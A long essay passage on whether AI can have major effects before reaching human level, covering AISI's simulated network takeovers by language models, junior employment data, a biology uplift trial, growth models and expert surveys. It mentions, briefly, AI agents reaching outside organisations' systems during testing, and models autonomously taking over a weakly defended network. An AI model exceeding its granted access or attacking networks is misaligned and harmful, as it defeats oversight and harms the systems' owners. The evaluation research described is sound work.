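In 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose fellows Etzioni surveyed, named speed and scale as the two key issues in controlling autonomous systems. Stephen Smith, who wrote its comment to the White House, argued that such systems can make decisions faster and more widely than people can monitor them. MIRI included this passage in its selection of the responses. Smith's example was high-speed trading, where firms were already in an "arms race" to decide as quickly as possible. He suggested that government consider limiting speed and scale in some settings. Smith also wrote there that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. This is consistent with his concern about speed and scale, because a trading program can lose a fortune in seconds even if it can process nothing except prices.

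Unlike trading programs, which are fast but do only one thing, newer systems can carry out long sequences of varied steps. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, from exploring the network to gaining full control. It estimated that people would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that this language model, made by Anthropic, was the first to take over the whole network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May a later version of the model had succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

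A system that succeeds 30% of the time can have large effects, because an attacker can run many copies of it. If ten attempts on one network were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Someone who tried once against each of a hundred similar networks would expect to take over about thirty. By AISI's estimate, human attackers would need 2,000 hours to work through the same hundred.

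Real networks would often be harder to attack. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start and directed it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. On a defended network, one clumsy attempt might alert the staff and make later ones less likely to work, so the attempts wouldn't be independent. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The finding is still serious because many organisations have weak defences.

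AI systems could change both cyber attack and defence a lot without causing much visible damage. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts that some sceptics are reassured because GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of tests, yet its release led to no catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a test score as a measure of real-world effects, but a weaker reason to expect the effects to stay small, since defenders use these systems too. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding software flaws.

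Supervision failed more directly in 2026, when AI agents, software that carries out tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions, reached the systems of outside organisations while their developers were testing them.

### Work that beginners used to do

If AI does some office work less well than people but much more cheaply, employers might first use it for the simpler tasks they give beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for signs of this in the records of ADP, an American payroll company. Their sample follows a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models and compared workers of different ages.

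They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, and even the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

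Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than pushing more of them out. The declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use it more as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The companion post, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), connects this with the difference between codified knowledge, which people can learn from a textbook, and tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. Language models learn from text, so they should be better at codified knowledge. A system can therefore lack an experienced worker's judgement and still compete with beginners, who also lack it.

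That is plausible, but the payroll records don't show how well or how cheaply AI does the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on economically valuable tasks and did worse the rest of the time. That result would fit the idea of cheap but inferior work, although test tasks are tidier than most jobs.

Another explanation for the fall in junior hiring is remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, use data on 243 million new hires and 407 million online job ads in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to argue that the occupations most exposed to AI are often the ones that moved most towards working from home. When they consider both factors together, remote work remains a strong predictor of falling junior hiring and the apparent effect of AI largely disappears, according to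 the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*. One mechanism, described in The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame for weak junior hiring* (2026), is that beginners need more supervision and learn by sitting near people who know the job. Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, also found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work and no consistent harm from exposure to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026).

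According to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, in the newsletter forklightning, the junior share of new hires in all four countries was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level on the day ChatGPT came out. AI that nobody could yet use can't have caused that part of the decline.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap remains when they control for remote work. They also find that the relative position of young workers in exposed occupations had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and worsened only afterwards. The two sides measure different things, and the number of young people in work can hold up for a while after their share of new hires starts to fall. Remote work could also keep harming beginners for years after it spreads, so the widening gap doesn't rule it out as a cause. But remote work doesn't easily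 explain why the losses would depend on whether people use AI to replace tasks or to help with them.

The gap also shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have isolated the effect of AI. At most, one can reasonably conclude that AI may have reduced openings for young people in some office jobs. That would matter a good deal to those people, but so far it is much smaller than the mass displacement many have predicted.

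### When the user lacks the same ability

People who worry about AI and biological weapons largely fear what AI might let its users do. A language model can't handle a test tube, but it might teach someone with no training how to make a virus. This fear has become more pressing because language models do well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do biology in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks without human guidance. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety filters. To count as a success, a participant had to complete the three core tasks: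 growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type that laboratories use to carry genes.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either, though 68.8% of AI users succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. AI users also tended to get further through the procedures even when they did not finish. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

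The trial gave much weaker evidence of danger than the written tests had, but it didn't show that AI gives no help. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The models also dated from mid-2025 and were well behind those available by the autumn of 2026. The result is best read as a measurement of what those models did for beginners, and it is a poor guide to what later models could do.

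The reasons the help fell short may remain true after the measured results are out of date. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials, and beginners lacked the knowledge to notice. Much of the remaining difficulty was manual technique, which is hard to convey in text. The participants lacked the manual skill and trained eye they needed, and AI could not supply them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

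On this view, AI should help more where the user can supply the abilities it lacks, or where the work does not require them. There is some support for both. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study in which beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on biological tasks that they could do entirely on a computer. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, a trial on beginners tests the people whom AI helps least. The review adds that AI-driven systems have already planned and carried out physical experiments on their own, and cheap laboratory automation would make AI's lack of hands matter less.

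The coached debaters could study everything the machine had written against them, but no amount of coaching would let them write 300 words in a second.

### What the Stanford panel expected

The AI100 panel correctly expected AI to have effects without general intelligence, but it expected those effects to come from specialised systems that each took years to build. It thought progress would differ from one field to the next because each field had its own problems to solve.

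Progress has been uneven, but the strengths and weaknesses often occur in a single system. Claude Opus 4.6, another of Anthropic's language models, out-raised the professional canvassers in the donation experiment and also completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, so fundraising and breaking into networks did not require separate systems. Yet AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, while it easily completes others that people find hard. In April, Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, but in a second simulation, of an industrial site, it got stuck on the part that involved ordinary office computing. The later version got through in three of ten attempts.

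General models make it harder to foresee effects by watching the technology. If each application took years to build, a government could follow the work in each field and see most effects coming. But a general model can gain abilities in several fields at once, including some its developer wasn't aiming for, and AISI's results improved substantially between two versions of the same model. A model's failure in one field is also a poor guide to what it can do in another. Someone who judged the models of 2025 by the DNA sequences they produced might have underestimated their ability to persuade people.

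The panel made its boldest predictions about transport. It expected self-driving cars to be common soon, and cited another report's prediction that they would be widely used by 2020. It had some reason for confidence. In 2004 no team finished a driverless race across a stretch of desert, but by 2016 Google's cars had driven more than 1.5 million miles.

The 2020 date was wrong. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but most cars still need a driver, and cities have not reorganised around self-driving vehicles. The panel's own forecast runs to 2030 and could still prove partly right. But "soon" was too optimistic, and the larger changes the panel expected in where people live and whether they own cars look unlikely in the four years that remain.

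Part of the reason may be that driving leaves so little room for error. An analyst loses a minute or so to a false flag, and an editor loses somewhat more to a poor first draft, but a driving mistake can kill someone before anybody can check it. A car that drives worse than a person therefore isn't worth buying at any price. Human supervision doesn't easily solve this. The AI100 panel doubted that cars with a driver on standby would work for long, because people who come to trust the car pay less attention and are less reliable when they have to take over.

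The panel was more accurate about household robots. It expected the cost and difficulty of building reliable machinery to limit these robots to narrow uses, which has largely proved true. It noted that the sixteen million Roomba vacuum cleaners in people's homes still worked only on flat floors.

Others in 2016 also expected the effects to begin with physical and routine service work. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, published that December, listed drivers and cashiers among those likely to lose their jobs or see them reorganised. Ten years later, economists are debating the effects on young software developers and customer-service staff. Much of their work produces text or code that a colleague can check before anyone relies on it, so it is far easier to give to a system that is often wrong.

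## Whether the missing abilities hold back the whole

If a program writes ten times as much code but the colleague who checks it reads no faster, most of the code goes unchecked and the firm can't use it. This is a serious objection to the idea that AI can have very large effects while it lacks many human abilities. Most valuable work consists of many tasks that depend on each other. Once AI has made some of them nearly instant, the others take up almost all the time, and making AI better at what it already does achieves little. If this objection is right, partial automation brings limited gains, and the largest gains come only when AI can do everything a process needs.

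### The arithmetic of a partly automated process

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI takes over 90 of them and does that part 100 times as fast. AI then needs 0.9 hours, but people still need 10 hours for the rest, so the project takes 10.9 hours. That is about nine times as fast as before, although AI is 100 times as fast. If f is the share of the work that AI takes over and s is the speed-up on that share, the speed-up of the whole project is:

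S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out what they can gain by adding processors.

| Share of the work automated | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

When a fast AI does half the work, making it ten times faster hardly shortens the project, because people still have to do the other half. The tasks left to people are *bottleneck tasks*, which AI can't yet do and which limit the output of the whole process. If AI is 100 times as fast as people, automating the last 1% of the work roughly doubles the speed of the project, as automating the first 50% did.

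The formula can overstate the speed-up from AI because it leaves out the time spent checking AI's work. Suppose people check everything AI does, and checking takes them a tenth of the time the work would have taken. In the 100-hour project, this adds nine hours, and the overall speed-up falls from ninefold to fivefold.

But a limited gain can still be very large. By Muehlhauser's figures, world output per person grew roughly 3.4-fold during the nineteenth century. If a whole economy followed the formula and AI were 100 times as fast as people, automating about 71% of the work would increase output by the same factor, with people still doing the other 29%. This calculation assumes that people whose work AI takes over can move into the remaining tasks, but a typist could not easily become a surgeon.

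The formula also assumes that every project needs the same tasks in the same proportions. But people often use more of what has become cheap and less of what has stayed expensive. A drug company with cheap simulations might test a million molecules on a computer and take fewer to the laboratory. Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is below one, the tasks are complements, and a shortage of one holds back the rest. If it is above one, doing more of one task can largely make up for a shortage of another.

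If half the tasks in an economy, by value, became 100 times as plentiful while people carried on with the other half as before, the effect on total output would depend on how easily one half could substitute for the other. In the production function economists most often use for this, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 means that output roughly doubles, and further progress on the automated half could never push it past double. With an elasticity of one, output rises tenfold and can keep rising without limit. With an elasticity of two, it rises about thirtyfold. The claim that partial automation has bounded effects therefore depends on the elasticity being below one. That is a reasonable assumption for a process as it stands, but people can redesign processes, so the limit may not hold in twenty years.

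### Weak links in models of growth

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied this reasoning to a whole economy. They assumed that tasks are complements, so the scarcest ones limit total output. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it, yet growth settles at about 2% a year and workers still earn around two-thirds of all income.

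This happens because machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend only a small share of their income on them. The economist William Baumol noticed the same pattern in the 1960s. As farming became much more productive, its share of the economy shrank. People increasingly spend their money on whatever has not become cheaper, and Aghion and colleagues concluded that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

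In the model, machines can also take over research. If tasks are complements, a one-off increase in research automation gives the economy more ideas but usually doesn't raise its long-run growth rate. Automation that continues year after year does raise it, because a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

Aghion and colleagues also asked when growth would explode, with incomes becoming infinite at a definite date. Nobody could have an infinite income, so such a result is best read as growth speeding up until the model no longer applies. If tasks are complements, this requires machines to do all of them. If the elasticity is exactly one, machines need to do only enough of them, and the condition is:

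σ/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ) > 1

Here α is the automated share of production, β is the automated share of research, σ is how strongly ideas raise output, and φ is how much old ideas help people find new ones. If α, β and φ are all one half, growth explodes whenever σ is above one half. So if machines do half the tasks, growth might be ordinary or explosive, depending largely on σ, which nobody has measured for AI.

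Even full automation might not be enough. New ideas may get harder to find, whether people or machines are looking for them. Physical limits may also restrict progress in something essential. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and economic growth has not accelerated. If they are right, a machine that could do everything a person can would remove one kind of bottleneck but leave others.

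Two recent models reach very different forecasts from this starting point. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had been confined to the tasks they already did in 1950. Most of the gain came from giving machines more tasks, as the weak-link view would suggest. But people were still doing a large part of the work throughout this period, so the estimate is also evidence that partial automation can matter a great deal.

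Jones and Tonetti then projected the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth speeds up for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. They describe their numbers as preliminary. They used ChatGPT's research tool to work out which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic".

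Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get an explosion much sooner. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce one within six years. Better software helps researchers elsewhere, and higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks don't change the result as long as machines take over tasks fast enough.

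Much of the disagreement is about how quickly the last tasks will be automated. Jones and Tonetti infer the pace from seventy years of automation by tractors, robots and computers, which is solid evidence only if AI resembles them. Davidson and colleagues use recent trends in AI, but they start by assuming that software research is fully automated, which is one of the main points in dispute. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review the wider literature and find stronger support for the claim that fully automating *production*, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically in almost any model. Automating research would speed this up but might not bring it about alone.

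Forecasts for the next ten years are smaller and also differ. Jones and Tonetti recall that Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel changed some of his empirical choices and got 0.7.

### The intelligence explosion and the people who fill the gaps

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a threshold in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people could. Those machines would design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

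Good's argument requires less than he assumed, because the machine only has to be skilled at AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper for policymakers, describes a loop in which AI systems that can do expert research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further. In this version, AI might cause enormous changes while still being unable to cook, nurse a patient or drive.

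The AI researcher Richard Ngo offered a general reason to doubt such thresholds in a 2021 discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI. He argued that at any stage, people will do whatever AI can't. If science requires 100 tasks and AI can do five, people do the other 95. Later, AI does 15 and people do 85. Work speeds up as AI takes on more, but there is no particular day when AI replaces people as the ones doing science, so the change should be gradual.

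Yudkowsky partly agreed, but he thought something like gap-filling was a reason to expect AI to have little effect on GDP before it became powerful enough to bypass the human economy altogether. Until then, it would mostly make small additions to what people already did. On his view, gap-filling makes the early stages look unremarkable without ensuring a gentle transition, so people could mistake those stages for evidence that nothing dramatic is coming.

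The speed-up formula gives some support to both Ngo and Yudkowsky. Suppose AI is 100 times as fast as people and takes over ten more of Ngo's 100 tasks each year. Science goes twice as fast after five years and about nine times as fast after nine. In the tenth year the speed-up rises from about nine to 100. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, even though people do the tasks AI can't yet do. Ngo's smooth path is more likely if the last few tasks are hard in different ways and AI masters them one at a time over many years, while Yudkowsky's is more likely if one advance lets AI do several of them at once.

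Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect that tasks which still need people may become economic bottlenecks, and that this will increase the pressure on companies to automate them. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, and they include Allan Dafoe, who argued with Etzioni in 2016. They suggest that if AI keeps accelerating, there could be a series of great changes rather than the single one people have imagined when AI reaches human level. These changes would come as AI helps bring breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another.

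Another doubt arises because machines have long helped to build machines. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* takes up an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers use computers to design faster chips, which go into better computers, which help them design the next chips. Some steps in this feedback loop have long been beyond any unaided human, but Intel's growth eventually slowed. Vinding adds that even a million times as many software developers would soon run short of hardware and energy.

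Intel is weaker evidence than it first appears, because its computers never replaced its engineers. The company shows what happens when only part of a loop is automated, and even people who believe in an intelligence explosion would expect the remaining human work to slow progress in that case. Vinding's point about hardware and energy doesn't have this weakness, because software can't copy a chip factory.

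Time is another possible limit. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* sets out the simplest model of the loop, in which better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same computers. In this model, progress explodes if algorithms have historically improved faster than the effort that went into them. But a million AI researchers may not get through a line of work a million times as fast as one, because each experiment may depend on the result of the last.

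There may still be a threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines *recursive criticality* as the point where an improvement in AI's research ability raises later research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. This point does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence. A system with serious gaps might reach it by speeding up the right parts of research, while even a system better than any human researcher might not if good ideas or computing power had become scarce.

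### Evidence from programming and AI research

Programming is currently the best place to look for bottlenecks, since AI does so much of it. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. If these are treated as speed-ups of 2.8 and 1.3, the formula implies that writing code was about 36% of the work of producing a release. This is only a rough illustration, because activity isn't the same as speed and 180% is the top of a range, but the share is plausible for a job that also includes deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks.

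AI companies report a similar gap between activity and results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available figures. It cites Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the lines of code merged per engineer per day at the company rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Yet Anthropic's staff reported becoming only about four times as productive. In an early 2026 survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers put their own gain at between 1.4 and 2 times. A year earlier, an influential study of experienced programmers found that AI made them slower. These figures cover different people and most are self-assessments, so the upward trend is more believable than any single number.

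Spending has risen even faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that went to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. These figures suggest that the company finds the agents useful, but they don't measure what it gets from them.

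METR ran a more direct test using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 improvements had together made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, and the contributors it interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the task, with a budget of up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions.

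The models started from a version that people had already improved dozens of times, so few easy gains were left. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it picks many apples on the first day but few on the tenth, even though many remain higher up.

Cunningham and colleagues use such evidence to ask whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without any increase in human researchers or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed one:

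- *The return to research.* Algorithms have needed about a third as much computing power each year for the same result, while research effort has also roughly tripled each year. That gives a value of about one.
- *The effect of AI's ability on research effort.* Nobody has measured this well.
- *The effect of better algorithms on AI's ability.* Cunningham and colleagues put this at about 6.5, on a scale derived from Epoch AI's index of model capabilities.

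The missing quantity therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on Epoch AI's index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI gave researchers no help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, the gain was about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about four. For a gain of 15% per point, researchers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

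Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a lower figure would support their conclusion more strongly. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, would come to only about 4% per point.

The conclusion is still sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three. With that figure and their other assumptions, the threshold falls to about 7%, and Anthropic's self-reported gain would be above it. But OpenAI's surge in spending suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. An average over 16 points may also hide a larger effect at the end. In a note for METR (2026), two of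 the co-authors acknowledge that the calibration is a very loose first draft and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It seems fair to conclude that the threshold has probably not been reached yet.

An acceleration could also begin and then fade. Suppose training a model involves two processes and AI improves only one of them. Progress speeds up until that process takes almost no resources, and then the other limits further gains, just as human tasks do in the speed-up formula. Or AI might become much better at work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and the tuning of algorithms, and improve slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term. AI could then solve old mathematical problems but change little in hospitals or on building sites.

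### Slow adoption

A system that can do a task has no effect on the economy until someone uses it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI will probably be a "normal technology", whose effects arrive slowly because organisations have to reorganise jobs, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Organisations also move more cautiously where a mistake could hurt someone. As Genewein and colleagues summarise this view, AI's effects would be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt.

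The figures so far are consistent with this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Like weak productivity statistics, these answers don't rule out large effects later, because they don't distinguish firms that have a capable system but haven't yet reorganised from firms whose work AI still can't do.

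Slow adoption is a separate bottleneck, and better AI might not remove it. Voters, regulators and neighbours can hold up a project however good the technology is. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States. If progress in AI continues to depend on more computing power, such opposition could slow the research loop as well as the wider economy.

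The argument is weaker where nobody has to wait for an organisation to change. An AI company that uses its own model for research is both developer and customer, and has a strong incentive to reorganise quickly. Criminals don't need a regulator's approval to use a new tool. AI laboratories and computer crime might therefore change rapidly while most offices in the same country carry on much as before.

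### What has to wait for the last tasks

An economy-wide growth explosion is the clearest example of an effect that probably requires near-complete automation. If tasks are complements, machines would have to do nearly everything that production and research need, including the physical work. Even then, scarce ideas or physical limits might prevent the explosion. A collapse in workers' share of income probably requires near-complete automation too. While machines lack a few essential abilities, people who have those abilities become more valuable, which is why workers in Aghion and colleagues' simulation keep most of the income. Trammell and Korinek expect workers' share to plummet once machines can do everything, though wages could rise or fall.

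A self-sustaining acceleration in AI research falls somewhere in between. Cunningham and colleagues' condition doesn't require AI to do all the research, so people could still be doing some of it when the acceleration began. Whether it lasted would depend on how soon the remaining human tasks, limited computing power or a shortage of data slowed it down.

Smaller effects can come much earlier. AI can double output by doing only about half the work, if it does that half very quickly and people can move to the rest. For many purposes, the relevant process is also narrower than the whole economy. Some processes need far fewer abilities than others, and a process rarely needs everything a human can do. In AISI's simulated attack, one of Anthropic's models completed every step in some of its attempts. The automated share of that process was 100%, so it didn't matter that the model couldn't do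 most of what people do.

Weak links may even bring some harms sooner. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging a single link in a chain can do great harm. Someone might need only an AI that is very good at breaking into computers to disrupt a financial system, whereas speeding up the whole system would require AI to take over most of the tasks that keep it running. The interdependence that delays the benefits of partial automation therefore does not protect against this kind of misuse.

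## Why "human level" does not mark a single point

Even if the largest effects have to wait until machines can do nearly everything, "human level" is a misleading name for that moment, because machines don't acquire human abilities all at once. They could add columns of figures faster than any accountant decades before they could tell a cat from a dog. Katja Grace (2015) pointed out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that if skills improve at different rates, a machine that has just acquired the last human skill will already be far beyond people at the skills it acquired earlier.

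Suppose that a machine needs ten abilities to match people at everything, and that it reaches human level in one of them every three years. When it reaches human level in the tenth, the first will have had 27 years to improve further and the fifth will have had 15. The machine will then be far better than people at most of these abilities and only equal to them at the tenth. Grace therefore thought the term "human level" misleadingly suggests a machine that competes with people on an even footing.

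Chess gives some idea of how far AI can surpass people at a single skill. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program first outrated every human player in 2006. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3,558, while the highest human rating ever was 2,882. Under the usual formula for chess ratings, a player with that lead should take about 98% of the points. The human and program ratings come from separate lists, so the comparison is rough.

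Grace's conclusion depends on skills continuing to improve after they pass the human level, but some can't. Draughts programs, for example, reached perfect play in 2007 and can't improve further. The overshoot would also be smaller if one advance brought many abilities at about the same time. This has partly happened with language models, though their abilities are still uneven.

One could instead call a machine human-level when it is *competitive* with a person, with some abilities above ours and some below. AI Impacts (2014), the forecasting project where Grace works, found this definition too loose, because a company might pay more for a microscope than for a worker, yet nobody thinks microscopes have reached human level. AI Impacts kept the stricter meaning, at least as good as a person at everything, but warned that the effects people predict from such a machine might occur before it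 exists.

### Which tasks, and at what price

Grace also distinguished a machine that can do what a person does at any cost from one that can do it as cheaply as a person. The first could plausibly arrive years before the second and would probably matter less to the economy, but people often imagine them arriving together.

The delay between AI matching people at any cost and matching them at human cost could be long or short. AI Impacts asked whether a machine that reproduced a person's behaviour for ten billion dollars a year would count as human-level. If the cost started there and halved every two years, it would take about 35 years to fall to a $50,000 salary. If it started at ten times that salary, it would take less than seven. AI Impacts noted that few AI applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggests a short delay. But some did, and an early system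 might also be very slow. It concluded that nobody could usefully predict the delay.

The right meaning of "human level" depends on the question. Employers won't replace their staff with something that costs a thousand times as much, so anyone forecasting wages or economic growth needs to know about human-level AI at human cost. A government that wanted one brilliant weapons designer might pay almost anything, so human-level AI at any cost would matter to it. AI Impacts likewise thought the any-cost meaning was the relevant one when asking whether a machine might acquire resources illicitly and cause destruction.

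Quality raises a similar problem. Machines that give slightly worse haircuts than people do could still be cheap enough to put every hairdresser out of business. On the other hand, if a few diners always insist on a human waiter, machines may never replace people in *every* job, but this would hardly matter to anyone else. AI Impacts used both examples to show that the test of "everything a human can do" can be too strict and can also miss the replacement of a whole occupation.

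### The 2016 expert survey

In May and June 2016, Grace and four colleagues tried to get firmer answers by asking researchers about precisely defined events. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team contacted 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and that 352 of them (21%) responded. The respondents differed only slightly from a sample of non-respondents in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin.

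Most respondents answered a question about HLMI, which the survey defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others answered a question about the *full automation of labour*, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were instructed to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury.

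Respondents collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years and full automation a 50% chance within 122 years. The forecasts differed by 77 years even though the two events sound almost the same.

These figures come from averaged forecasts, though people often describe them as medians. Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. Half were asked for the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, and the rest for its chance of happening by a given year. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The plain medians appear in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

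| Event | Years until a 50% chance (median) | Chance within 20 years (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can replace truck drivers | 10 | 75% |
| Machines can replace retail salespeople | 13.5 | 60% |
| Machines can replace surgeons | 30 | 20% |
| HLMI | 40 | 10% |
| Machines can replace AI researchers | 50 | 1% |
| Full automation of labour | 90 | 0.01% |

Using the plain medians shrinks the gap from 77 years to 50 but doesn't close it. The answers also come in an impossible order. If machines can do *every* task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in every job, including AI research. HLMI therefore can't come before full automation or the automation of AI research, yet the median respondent put it ten years before the automation of AI research.

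Each question went to different people, so individual respondents were not necessarily contradicting themselves. But the groups should have held roughly the same beliefs, because the researchers assigned the questions at random. Chance could explain some of the difference, since *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 97 people answered the question about full automation and 259 answered the one about HLMI. It can't easily explain why the gap returned in two later surveys. In 2022 the combined forecasts were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation. In 2023, with 2,778 participants, they were 2047 and 2116.

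Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Before forecasting full automation, respondents had to consider particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name one that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of difficulties they overlook when considering "tasks" in general. They may also have pictured physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or ignored the instruction to disregard adoption. Only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some may have allowed for a disaster when forecasting full automation.

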